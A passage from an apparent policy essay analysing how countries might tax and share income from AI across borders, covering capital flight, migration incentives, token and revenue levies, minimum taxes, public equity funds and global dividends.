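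Chips are probably the strongest limit for now. Forethought notes that no country, not even Taiwan, could make them alone without a large initial loss of output. Chips also become obsolete quickly, which lets capital leave a high-tax country fast but makes a haven dependent on new deliveries. If its chips lose 30% of their value each year, a haven under an export ban will have about a third of its original chip capital left after three years.

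But an export ban might not help the countries that want to tax AI. The United States has the most influence over where advanced chips go, and it has already threatened restrictions over digital services taxes. Forethought expects companies to compete fiercely to sell AI abroad, which would make any ban expensive for the country imposing it.

A haven also needs customers, and as long as most of them live in other countries, those countries can tax the sales or shut the haven's products out. Their leverage would weaken if the haven's robot factories sold mostly to one another, and by then the haven might be the market that everyone else wanted to enter.

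The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, replied to Trammell and Patel that governments can impose capital controls, meaning limits on moving money abroad, and can force weaker jurisdictions to cooperate. He thinks the major powers could have a wealth tax on Earth if they wanted one. He questions whether voters would still control those powers once voters were no longer needed as workers or soldiers, and whether humans would still own the capital. His claim that governments can force cooperation seems right about tiny havens, but it is less convincing if one of the major powers is the haven, as the American exemption from the minimum tax suggests.

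Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that if every country taxes capital equally, owners have nowhere to move it but can still save less and spend more, so some machines never get built. While people still have jobs, fewer machines mean lower wages, and workers end up paying much of the tax. Albrecht regards an economy in which labour earns nothing as an extreme case that may never arrive. His argument therefore applies mainly to the decades before it, when capital could already be very mobile and most people would still depend on their pay.

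He also questions the very high returns. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3% on top, a new machine has to earn 33% a year before anyone will buy it. Returns might not stay above that level forever, especially if land became scarce. Slower growth would make the haven in the earlier example much less of a threat, although the fast loss of value would still let capital leave a high-tax country.

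### Where the owners would live

Moving a company is expensive largely because it has to bring its employees. Suppose a firm could save $100 million a year in tax by moving, and each employee would want $100,000 to relocate. With 5,000 employees, the move costs $500 million, or five years of savings. With 50 employees, it costs $5 million, which the firm recovers in less than three weeks.

Automation could also weaken the founder's own tie to the place. If AI systems did the research and ran the company, a founder like Sergey Brin would have less reason to go to the office and a stronger claim to have left California. AI managers might also prevent the losses that some Norwegian firms suffered after their owners moved abroad. Trammell and Patel expect entrepreneurs themselves to become "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". An heir with shares in a fully automated company can collect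 the dividends from anywhere.

So far AI has had the opposite effect, and California's share of start-up investment has grown. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks technology investors who threaten to leave are mostly bluffing, because they would lose contact with everyone else in the industry. But he says wealth taxes do drive people out and would destroy San Francisco as a technology centre. Evidence from Europe suggests that wealth taxes have much milder effects.

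Specialist workers help hold a cluster together, and full automation would remove the need for them, but an automated factory might still benefit from being close to the factory that makes its parts. A cluster of machines could therefore survive, perhaps next to a power station instead of a university, and its owners would not need to live there.

Owners may still want to live near other people. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel said that the richest people already spend much of their money on things other people do for them, such as martial arts lessons. A city could keep its billionaires after losing its offices if they had friends there and liked its restaurants. This would help a government that taxes owners where they live, but only if nearby low-tax places were less appealing, and Monaco, for example, also has plenty of restaurants.

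We can't tell from this how large the semi-elasticity would become. Ties to family and friends probably explain much of why so few people emigrate to avoid tax today, and automation wouldn't obviously weaken them. But the people in the European studies also had companies to run. If owners no longer had that reason to stay, the low Scandinavian estimates would be a weak basis for predicting what they would do.

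### When transfers replace wages

Most people who move to a richer country gain mainly through higher wages. Suppose a call-centre worker earns $5,000 a year at home and could earn $30,000 in the imagined state, where everyone also gets a $5,000 dividend. Moving would raise her income by $30,000, of which the dividend is a sixth. Now suppose automation eliminates both jobs, her own country pays her nothing, and the imagined state has raised its dividend to $20,000. Moving would then raise her income by $20,000, all of it from the dividend.

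We can't use the Danish estimates to predict how many people would respond to that, because they come from a time when newcomers could hope for a job. Alaska's experience is no better a guide, since the people who left when oil jobs disappeared could look for work in other states. If there were little work anywhere, a difference in dividends would be one of the few financial reasons left to prefer one place over another.

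Eligibility rules would also matter far more. Today, the call-centre worker would give up $25,000 in dividends during a five-year wait but earn $150,000 from her job. After automation, she would have nothing to live on for those five years unless she had savings or received other state support. A waiting period that mildly discourages migrants now would in practice exclude almost all poor migrants.

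Full automation would also change whether the host government gains money by admitting her. If she earns $30,000, pays $9,000 in tax and receives a dividend and public services that cost $8,000, the state gains $1,000 a year. Without a job, she might pay $3,000 in sales tax and cost $23,000, so the state would lose $20,000 a year. A million people like her would cost it $20 billion a year. These figures are invented, and many migrants already cost more than they pay in tax, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

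The same thing would happen with the people already there. Ieong and colleagues point out that most rich countries tax wages more heavily than profits, so a government that loses a worker's income tax doesn't get all of it back from the company that replaced the worker. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect wages gradually to stop being people's main source of income. Voters who depended on the dividend would then have a direct interest in limiting the number of claimants, and would no longer need foreigners to staff hospitals or build houses.

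This weakens Ruhs's argument for limiting migrants' benefits so that countries will admit more of them. Kuwait lets foreigners in because it wants their work. If robots could clean houses and build roads, excluding foreigners from the oil money would no longer persuade the government to admit them. Most of those already there would have to leave when their jobs ended, and they and the relatives they send money to would be worse off.

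Charles Kenny of the Center for Global Development describes almost the reverse situation in *Can we sustain progress and convergence in an ageing world?* He argues that more migration could keep the world economy growing and help poorer countries catch up over the next fifty years, as populations age. His argument depends on ageing countries needing workers. If they buy robots instead, they lose the main selfish reason to open their borders.

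Governments would still compete for capital owners who brought taxable wealth, and perhaps for nannies, musicians and others whose customers prefer a human. Families and refugees would still have claims to admission that don't depend on work, and some voters would want to honour those claims.

Losing a job also frees people to leave. Someone with a $20,000 dividend and no job might prefer a cheaper country with better weather. Requiring residence to collect the dividend would keep many of these people at home. If citizens could collect it abroad, the state would pay them the same amount and lose the sales tax on their spending.

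### Slower catch-up and the pressure to migrate

Many poor countries have grown by using cheap labour to make goods for richer ones. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) warns that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made by joining the world economy. AI reduces the need for the labour and natural resources that many of these countries sell, and it tends to favour a few winners, most of them in rich countries. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* makes the same case for online services, because a company that can rent an AI worker has little reason to hire lower-paid workers abroad.

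Trammell and Patel consider the extreme case, in which workers no longer add anything to production. A poor country now grows quickly by importing equipment and know-how that make its underused workers more productive. Under full automation, that source of growth would disappear, and each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. On average, the poorest countries began growing faster than the richest only around the 1990s, not about 75 years ago as Trammell and Patel say. Because this catching up is so recent, it may be easier to stop.

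Before full automation, capital could move from developing countries to rich ones. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) found this in a model of robots, where the outflow lowers a developing country's output for a time. One likely reason for the outflow is that replacing a $50,000 worker with a robot saves more than replacing a $5,000 worker. If robots replace only unskilled labour, a country with many unskilled workers may lose output permanently.

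After full automation, wages would no longer influence where capital goes, and a poor country with sunshine and empty land might attract a lot of it. That wouldn't necessarily make its people richer. In the framework that Growiec and colleagues use, the returns on foreign-owned capital go abroad. If foreigners owned 80% of a country's robots and the robots earned $100 billion, local owners would get $20 billion. The government could tax the other $80 billion at source, but it would risk losing the next factory to a neighbour.

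Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, model a temporary but possibly long-lasting gap between rich and poor countries, which opens because rich economies are better prepared and adopt AI first. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, think that access to AI matters less than the capacity to use new knowledge productively. That would put countries with weak schools and badly run firms at a disadvantage, unless AI can supply some of the missing skill. In the interview with Patel, Imas said mobile banking is far more common in Nigeria than in Germany, so a poor country can sometimes skip a stage of development.

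Even a temporary lag behind the leading countries would matter more if growth were fast. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, published a model in which a fully automated economy eventually grows by about 18% a year. If the leading countries grow by 2% a year, a country ten years behind them on the same path is about 18% poorer. If they grow by 18%, it is 81% poorer, and its people could multiply their income by five if they moved to a leading country and received an average share of its income.

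Their own incomes would be growing by 18% too, so many who can't afford the journey now could afford it within a few years. They might also feel less need to leave, since a family whose income doubles every four or five years has a good reason to stay. No one knows which effect would be stronger. The pressure to emigrate would be worst in a country that stopped growing because its exports had lost their buyers and it had no AI income of its own to share.

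## Proposals for taxing and sharing AI income across borders

A country with no AI companies, data centres or billionaires can still tax what its people spend on AI services. It doesn't need other countries' agreement to do this, so for most of the world this is the easiest way to get some revenue from AI. More ambitious plans require a treaty, or shares in companies that another country controls. The plans also differ in who receives the money, from the citizens of one state to everyone on Earth.

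### Taxing what people buy

Korinek and Lockwood begin with a stage in which machines do most of the work but people still do most of the consuming. Taxes on wages then raise less and less. In their model, the most that such a tax can collect, as a share of the economy's output, is

*s* ÷ (1 + *ε* × *s*)

where *s* is the share of output that goes to workers and *ε* measures how much people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If *ε* is 0.5, the government could collect up to 49% of output when workers earn 65% of it, but less than 10% when they earn 10%.

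Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on a consumption tax and pay everyone an equal transfer. Under a constant 25% tax, $100 buys $80 of goods. This has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. Saving doesn't reduce the bill, because someone who invests the $100 at 5% and spends it next year pays $21 instead of $20, which is worth the same today. So the tax doesn't discourage investment, and it taxes existing fortunes when their owners spend them. They roughly calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all current American taxes.

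Their model has no borders, so it can't show whether the tax resists capital flight. There is reason to expect that it would, because countries charge value-added tax on imports and refund it on exports. If OpenAI moved its head office to Dubai and its patents to Bermuda, a subscriber in France would still pay French tax on the subscription. To avoid it, the subscriber would have to move, shop abroad or lie about where they live. Newcomers also start contributing immediately. Someone who spends all of a $5,000 dividend returns $1,000 of it through a 25% tax added to prices.

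The tax takes a much smaller share from the owners of AI companies. A founder worth $10 billion who spends $20 million a year at home would pay $4 million, or 0.04% of the fortune. California's billionaires pay five times that share of their wealth in state income tax, and even that seems very little. A founder who spends the money in Monaco pays nothing at home. The argument that savers pay later holds only if they or their heirs eventually spend the money in the country.

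Korinek and Lockwood expect this problem to become severe in a later stage, when a few owners have all they want and AI systems reinvest most of what they produce. They would then tax AI capital directly. They compare choosing the rate to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest version, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%. But capital that can cross borders may leave before it is taxed. With a mobility semi-elasticity of 10, a 4% tax would drive away about a third of the tax base.

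Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, finds these changes less radical, because most rich countries already have a value-added tax and tax dividends and corporate profits despite the theoretical objections. He thinks taxing capital owners can make the economic system more legitimate, which may be worth more than the lost investment. He would also rather subsidise work that people find meaningful than pay a large basic income. Legitimacy is a reason for a government to tax capital, but it does not stop capital from moving to a neighbour with lower rates.

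### Token taxes and levies on AI revenue

Wossnig lists several American proposals to tax AI use. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on each token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, included a token tax in a plan to fund retraining. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10% surcharge on what customers pay for tokens, with the money reserved for displaced workers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a 3% levy on revenue from model use.

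A fixed charge per token would be hard to keep at a sensible level. Dave Friedman, a critic whom Wossnig discusses, says token prices have fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $10. After a year at that rate of decline, the price would be 5 cents and the tax would be 20 times the price. Providers also design the software that divides text into tokens, so they can reduce the count without changing the service. And if the United States taxes only American providers, customers can switch to foreign ones.

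Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when people buy them for their own use, because taxing the AI services that a hospital or factory buys raises its costs and discourages it from using a productive tool. They would collect the tax through the value-added tax system, which already refunds businesses for the tax they pay on purchases.

Revenue is a better tax base than a token count, and a tax on it can fall on rent. Suppose a chatbot company earns the most by charging $20 a month, and serving another subscriber costs it almost nothing. If a government takes 10% of its revenue, $20 is still the best price, because the price that maximizes revenue also maximizes the 90% the company keeps. The tax then comes out of the company's profit. If serving subscribers is expensive, or competitors keep prices close to cost, customers pay much more of the tax.

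Wossnig used a simulation to compare taxes on AI in two kinds of country. It follows 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world over 600 periods, and counts every payment as someone else's income. In a country that owns its AI companies, such as the United States, the rent from AI stays in the country and increases inequality, but a wealth tax can reach it because the owners are residents. A country that imports AI, such as Britain, pays the rent to foreign owners as a licence fee. Corporate tax misses this fee because it is deductible, and a wealth tax can't reach owners who live abroad.

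The simulation assumes that the AI rent is a quarter of the value added in office and other cognitive work, which comes to about 13% of national output. These are its long-run results for an importing country.

| Policy | Revenue, as a share of output | Foreign ownership of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
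| 30% tax on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

In a country with output of $50,000 per person, the tax on licence fees could pay for a dividend of about $2,000 a year. The robot tax raises less because it taxes income from machines that earn little more than a normal return.

Wossnig calls both the levy and the tax on licence fees source-based, but the levy is closer to a destination-based tax because it applies to AI revenue from customers in the country. Moving the servers abroad therefore doesn't affect it. This result follows largely from how the model defines the tax base, as Wossnig acknowledges, so it isn't evidence that a real tax office could measure that base. When the simulated owner can book the rent in a low-tax country, revenue from the full set of taxes falls from 7.6% of output to 5.3%.

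The assumed rent is also far larger than what AI developers earn now. Thirteen percent of Britain's output is roughly $500 billion a year, while Anthropic's worldwide revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The foreign ownership figures depend on foreign owners spending all their rent on assets in the importing country. If they instead take it all home as goods, their share falls to zero. If AI companies can offer less when taxes rise, output falls to about 78% of its untaxed level, although tax revenue still increases with the tax rate.

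Each importing country could introduce such a levy alone, but the simulation leaves out American retaliation, which has already pushed Canada and India to drop digital taxes. A 30% tax on licence fees would also exceed the limits in most tax treaties. Wossnig suggests that countries unwilling to risk a trade dispute could support open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition from these models would lower prices for customers and reduce the rent that leaves the country, but it would also leave less to tax, and the government would have no money for a dividend.

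### A higher minimum tax on global profits

In an essay, Windfall Trust, which studies ways to share AI wealth, proposes building on the 2021 international tax agreement. The minimum rate for the largest and most profitable multinationals would rise from 15% to perhaps 25%. Countries where a company has customers could tax up to half of its profit above a 10% margin, instead of the quarter proposed under Pillar One of the agreement. Each government would keep its own revenue and decide whom to pay.

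For the earlier group with $100 billion of revenue and $40 billion of profit, a country with 5% of the sales could then tax $750 million of profit instead of $375 million. Countries with many users and few AI companies would benefit noticeably. According to Windfall Trust, Google pays more than 80% of its corporate tax in the United States but earns less than half of its revenue there.

The essay says that giving customers' countries a larger share wouldn't change total tax, which is true only if tax rates are the same everywhere. If $7.5 billion of profit moved from a country that taxes it at 15% to countries that tax it at 25%, companies would pay $750 million more.

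Windfall Trust gives a "ballpark" estimate that the 25% minimum would raise at least $400 billion a year. It starts from an OECD estimate of $155–190 billion for the 15% rate. It also cites an EU Tax Observatory estimate that raising the rate from 15% to 21% would increase the EU's revenue from about €80 billion to nearly €170 billion. If worldwide revenue grew at the same pace up to 25%, it would reach roughly $450–550 billion. The $400 billion estimate is therefore a reasonable extrapolation, but it is only two to two and a half times the OECD figure, whereas the essay also says the higher rate would raise "several times more".

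Actual revenue would probably be lower. If the $400 billion includes revenue from the existing minimum tax, the higher rate would have to raise at least another $210 billion, which means collecting the full ten extra percentage points on more than $2 trillion of profit. American companies earn a large share of the profit now taxed below 25%, much of it at home, where the American exemption stops other countries from collecting the difference. The estimate also covers drug makers, banks and every other large multinational, so AI companies would pay only part of it.

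A higher rate for bigger profits doesn't necessarily fall on rent, either. A company that makes $100 billion on $1.5 trillion of investment earns less than 7%, which may be no more than a normal return. A much smaller company could earn a far higher return and pay the lower rate. Windfall Trust recognises a related problem, that large companies might split into smaller ones to avoid the top rate.

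According to the essay, the plan has little chance at present, but crises can quickly make radical ideas acceptable, as the Second World War did for the international monetary system and the pandemic did for cash payments to households. A severe AI recession might change many governments' minds, but it's harder to see why the United States would let other countries tax more of its companies' profits just when it needed the revenue itself. Trammell and Patel's case for a global tax on capital faces the same obstacle.

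A group such as the EU could do part of this without American consent by raising its members' domestic top-up taxes, which American companies still have to pay. But every member state must agree to EU tax laws, so Ireland would have to support a measure that encouraged companies to book their profits outside the EU.

### Owning part of the companies

Like Alaska's oil fund, a public fund that owned shares in AI companies would keep its claim on them even if their founders emigrated or their profits moved abroad, but the shares would be difficult to acquire.

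A government can buy shares in AI companies, but the price already includes the profits that investors expect. If it pays $100 billion for a tenth of a $1 trillion company, it will earn more than an ordinary return only if the company does better than expected. Buying shares is therefore closer to insurance than to redistribution. Korinek and Lockwood value it as insurance because the shares should gain the most if AI takes over the work that governments now tax. Any country with savings can do this alone, as Ireland's fund does, but most poor countries can't afford to.

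A tax that companies pay in shares gives the public a stake in them without the government having to buy shares. Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to impose a one-time tax of this kind on large AI companies and use it to start a public fund. For example, a company with 900 million shares could issue another 100 million to the fund, which would then own 10% of the company. The company doesn't need cash to pay the tax, and its shareholders don't have to sell any shares. Officials also don't have to value the company, which was a major problem in California, because the fund receives a fixed percentage of the shares whatever the company is worth.

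Existing shareholders lose a tenth of their holdings under such a tax. Korinek and Lockwood accept that an unexpected tax on existing wealth does less economic damage than a continuing tax on the normal return to capital. They still consider it impractical, because investors may see it as expropriation and expect the government to repeat it. Future founders might also start their companies elsewhere, as with California's tax.

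AI companies have made related proposals. In 2021, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that large companies contribute shares to a fund that would pay every American citizen annually, and Faivre and Cen note that OpenAI has revived the idea in a recent policy paper. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also called for more revenue from capital gains and corporate income, and that Amodei said in 2025 that a solution would involve "taxes on people like me". No such tax is close to passing, which makes these statements easy to make.

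In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a windfall clause, which relies on a contract instead of a tax. An AI developer would agree to give away part of its profit once that profit passed a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output, or more than $1 trillion a year. Even Samsung, at its record quarterly pace, would make only about $320 billion in a year. The high threshold makes the clause easier to agree to, because signing costs a company almost nothing today, but it also means the clause may never pay out. Yelizarova adds in *The Missing Institution* that companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits to stay below a threshold.

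| Proposal | How the public gets a share | Who benefits | How companies or owners could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund that buys shares | The government pays the market price | Whoever the government chooses | By refusing to sell, if the company is private |
| Sanders's bill | Large AI companies pay a one-time tax in stock | The public, through a fund | By founding new companies abroad |
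| Altman's equity fund | Large companies contribute shares | All American citizens | By founding new companies abroad |
| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Technology firms contribute money | Workers, infrastructure and environmental projects | Depends on how the law defines the contributors |
| Windfall clause | Companies promise part of any extreme profit | Humanity at large | By not signing, or by keeping profit below the threshold |

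A public stake can still lose value after the fund acquires it. Managers could sell new shares cheaply to insiders, or transfer the best model to another company that the founders own. The fund would then depend on courts, perhaps in another country, to protect small shareholders. New shares sold at a fair price do the fund no harm, because it then owns a smaller part of a richer company. Yelizarova also warns that the gains from AI may be spread among developers, cloud companies, chip makers and ordinary firms that automate their work, so a fund could easily own the wrong companies. Politicians can also spend the money on something else, as Alaska's politicians did.

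Even a large stake would pay for only a modest dividend at first. If the United States received 10% of companies worth a total of $20 trillion and withdrew 5% of its stake each year, it could distribute $100 billion, or about $300 per American. The money could also come too late for displaced workers. Jackson and Kanik model a monopoly that produces AI and find that, early on, its profits grow more slowly than these workers' losses. A profit tax can't fully compensate those workers until AI becomes more productive, so the government also has to tax people whose wages are rising.

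### Who receives the money

A national government that raises the money still has to choose between paying residents and paying citizens. Löffler (2021), in *Questioning the feasibility and justice of basic income accounting for migration*, argues that either choice shrinks the tax base. Her model has equally rich countries and a basic income funded by a flat tax on earnings. Low-paid people gain if they are eligible, and high-paid people lose. She assumes the same number of people move in each group.

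Suppose low-paid workers earn $20,000, high-paid workers earn $80,000, and one citizen and one foreigner at each wage level decide to move. Under a residence rule, the two low-paid people arrive and the two high-paid people leave, so taxable earnings fall by $120,000. Under a citizenship rule, the low-paid citizen comes home, but the low-paid foreigner leaves because foreigners pay the tax and receive nothing. The two high-paid people also leave, so taxable earnings fall by $160,000, which is $40,000 more than under the residence rule, even though the citizenship rule attracts no foreign claimants.

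Löffler's result is a useful warning about taxing foreigners' wages to pay citizens, but it applies much less to a dividend funded by AI profits. A foreign nurse who pays no extra tax has no reason to leave just because her neighbours receive a dividend. Kuwait's citizens-only benefits haven't kept foreign workers away. The result also depends on countries being equally rich and on equal numbers moving in each group, and Löffler derives neither condition from migration data.

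Another solution is to pay people on both sides of the border. Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2010) argue in *Basic Income, Globalization and Migration* that a European payment would relieve the pressure on member states to undercut each other's taxes and benefits. Van Parijs later proposed a euro-dividend averaging €200 a month for every legal resident, funded by a value-added tax of around 20%.

An EU-wide payment would reduce the reward for moving between member states. Suppose the Netherlands pays €5,000 a year and Bulgaria pays nothing. A Bulgarian who moves to the Netherlands gains €5,000 a year, before counting wages and living costs. If the EU paid everyone €2,400 and the Netherlands cut its own payment to €2,600, Dutch residents would still receive €5,000, but the gain from moving would fall to €2,600. If the EU funded the full €5,000 for everyone, the gain would fall to zero. The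 money would also buy more in Bulgaria, which would give some people a reason to stay or return. Wages would still differ widely, so people would still move for jobs.

Van Parijs and Vanderborght prefer an unconditional payment, the euro-dividend, to an earlier proposal, the Eurostipendium, which would have paid about $100 a month to Europeans with incomes below roughly $450. Under that proposal, someone who earned $440 would have ended up with $540, more than someone who earned $460 and received nothing. The euro-dividend avoids this problem but costs far more. At €200 a month for about 450 million people, it would cost almost €1.1 trillion a year, more than five times the EU's budget. Every member government would have to agree to fund it, and richer countries would pay in more than their residents received.

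A global dividend would extend the same idea to people who have no legal right to move to a richer country. Yelizarova proposes regular payments to individuals from a worldwide fund, starting with the poorest communities. The money could come from shares in AI companies, national taxes, or charges on firms that replace many of their workers. The moral argument is that everyone has a claim on the proceeds because AI developers built their systems from public data and centuries of shared human knowledge.

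Windfall Trust's $400 billion would pay each person on Earth about $50 a year. If it went only to the poorest billion people, they would each receive $400 a year, more than half the income of someone who lives on $2 a day. The payment could give people a reason to stay in their home country, although some would use it to pay for a move abroad that they couldn't afford before. The $400 would do little to close the gap with a country that paid its own residents $20,000.

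The fund would also have to ensure that its payments reach people. Van Parijs and Vanderborght warn that governments could exaggerate their populations or keep the payments for themselves, so they prefer a system that pays individuals directly. They suggest that a worldwide scheme could begin with people over 60 or 65, which would make it cheaper and easier to run. Rich countries would also receive a larger share of the money at first because people live longer there, and Van Parijs and Vanderborght think this could help win those countries' support.

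The United States would have the least reason to join. If American companies supplied half of a $400 billion fund, they would pay in $200 billion, while Americans, about 4% of the world's population, would receive around $17 billion. Yelizarova thinks governments might come to support redistribution because mass unemployment leaves companies without customers. But a government with that worry would probably prefer to pay its own citizens first. Other countries could start a fund without the United States by pooling levies on the AI services their residents buy. Much of the money would come from customers in places like Germany and Japan, whose voters would have to agree to share it with people in countries that buy little AI.
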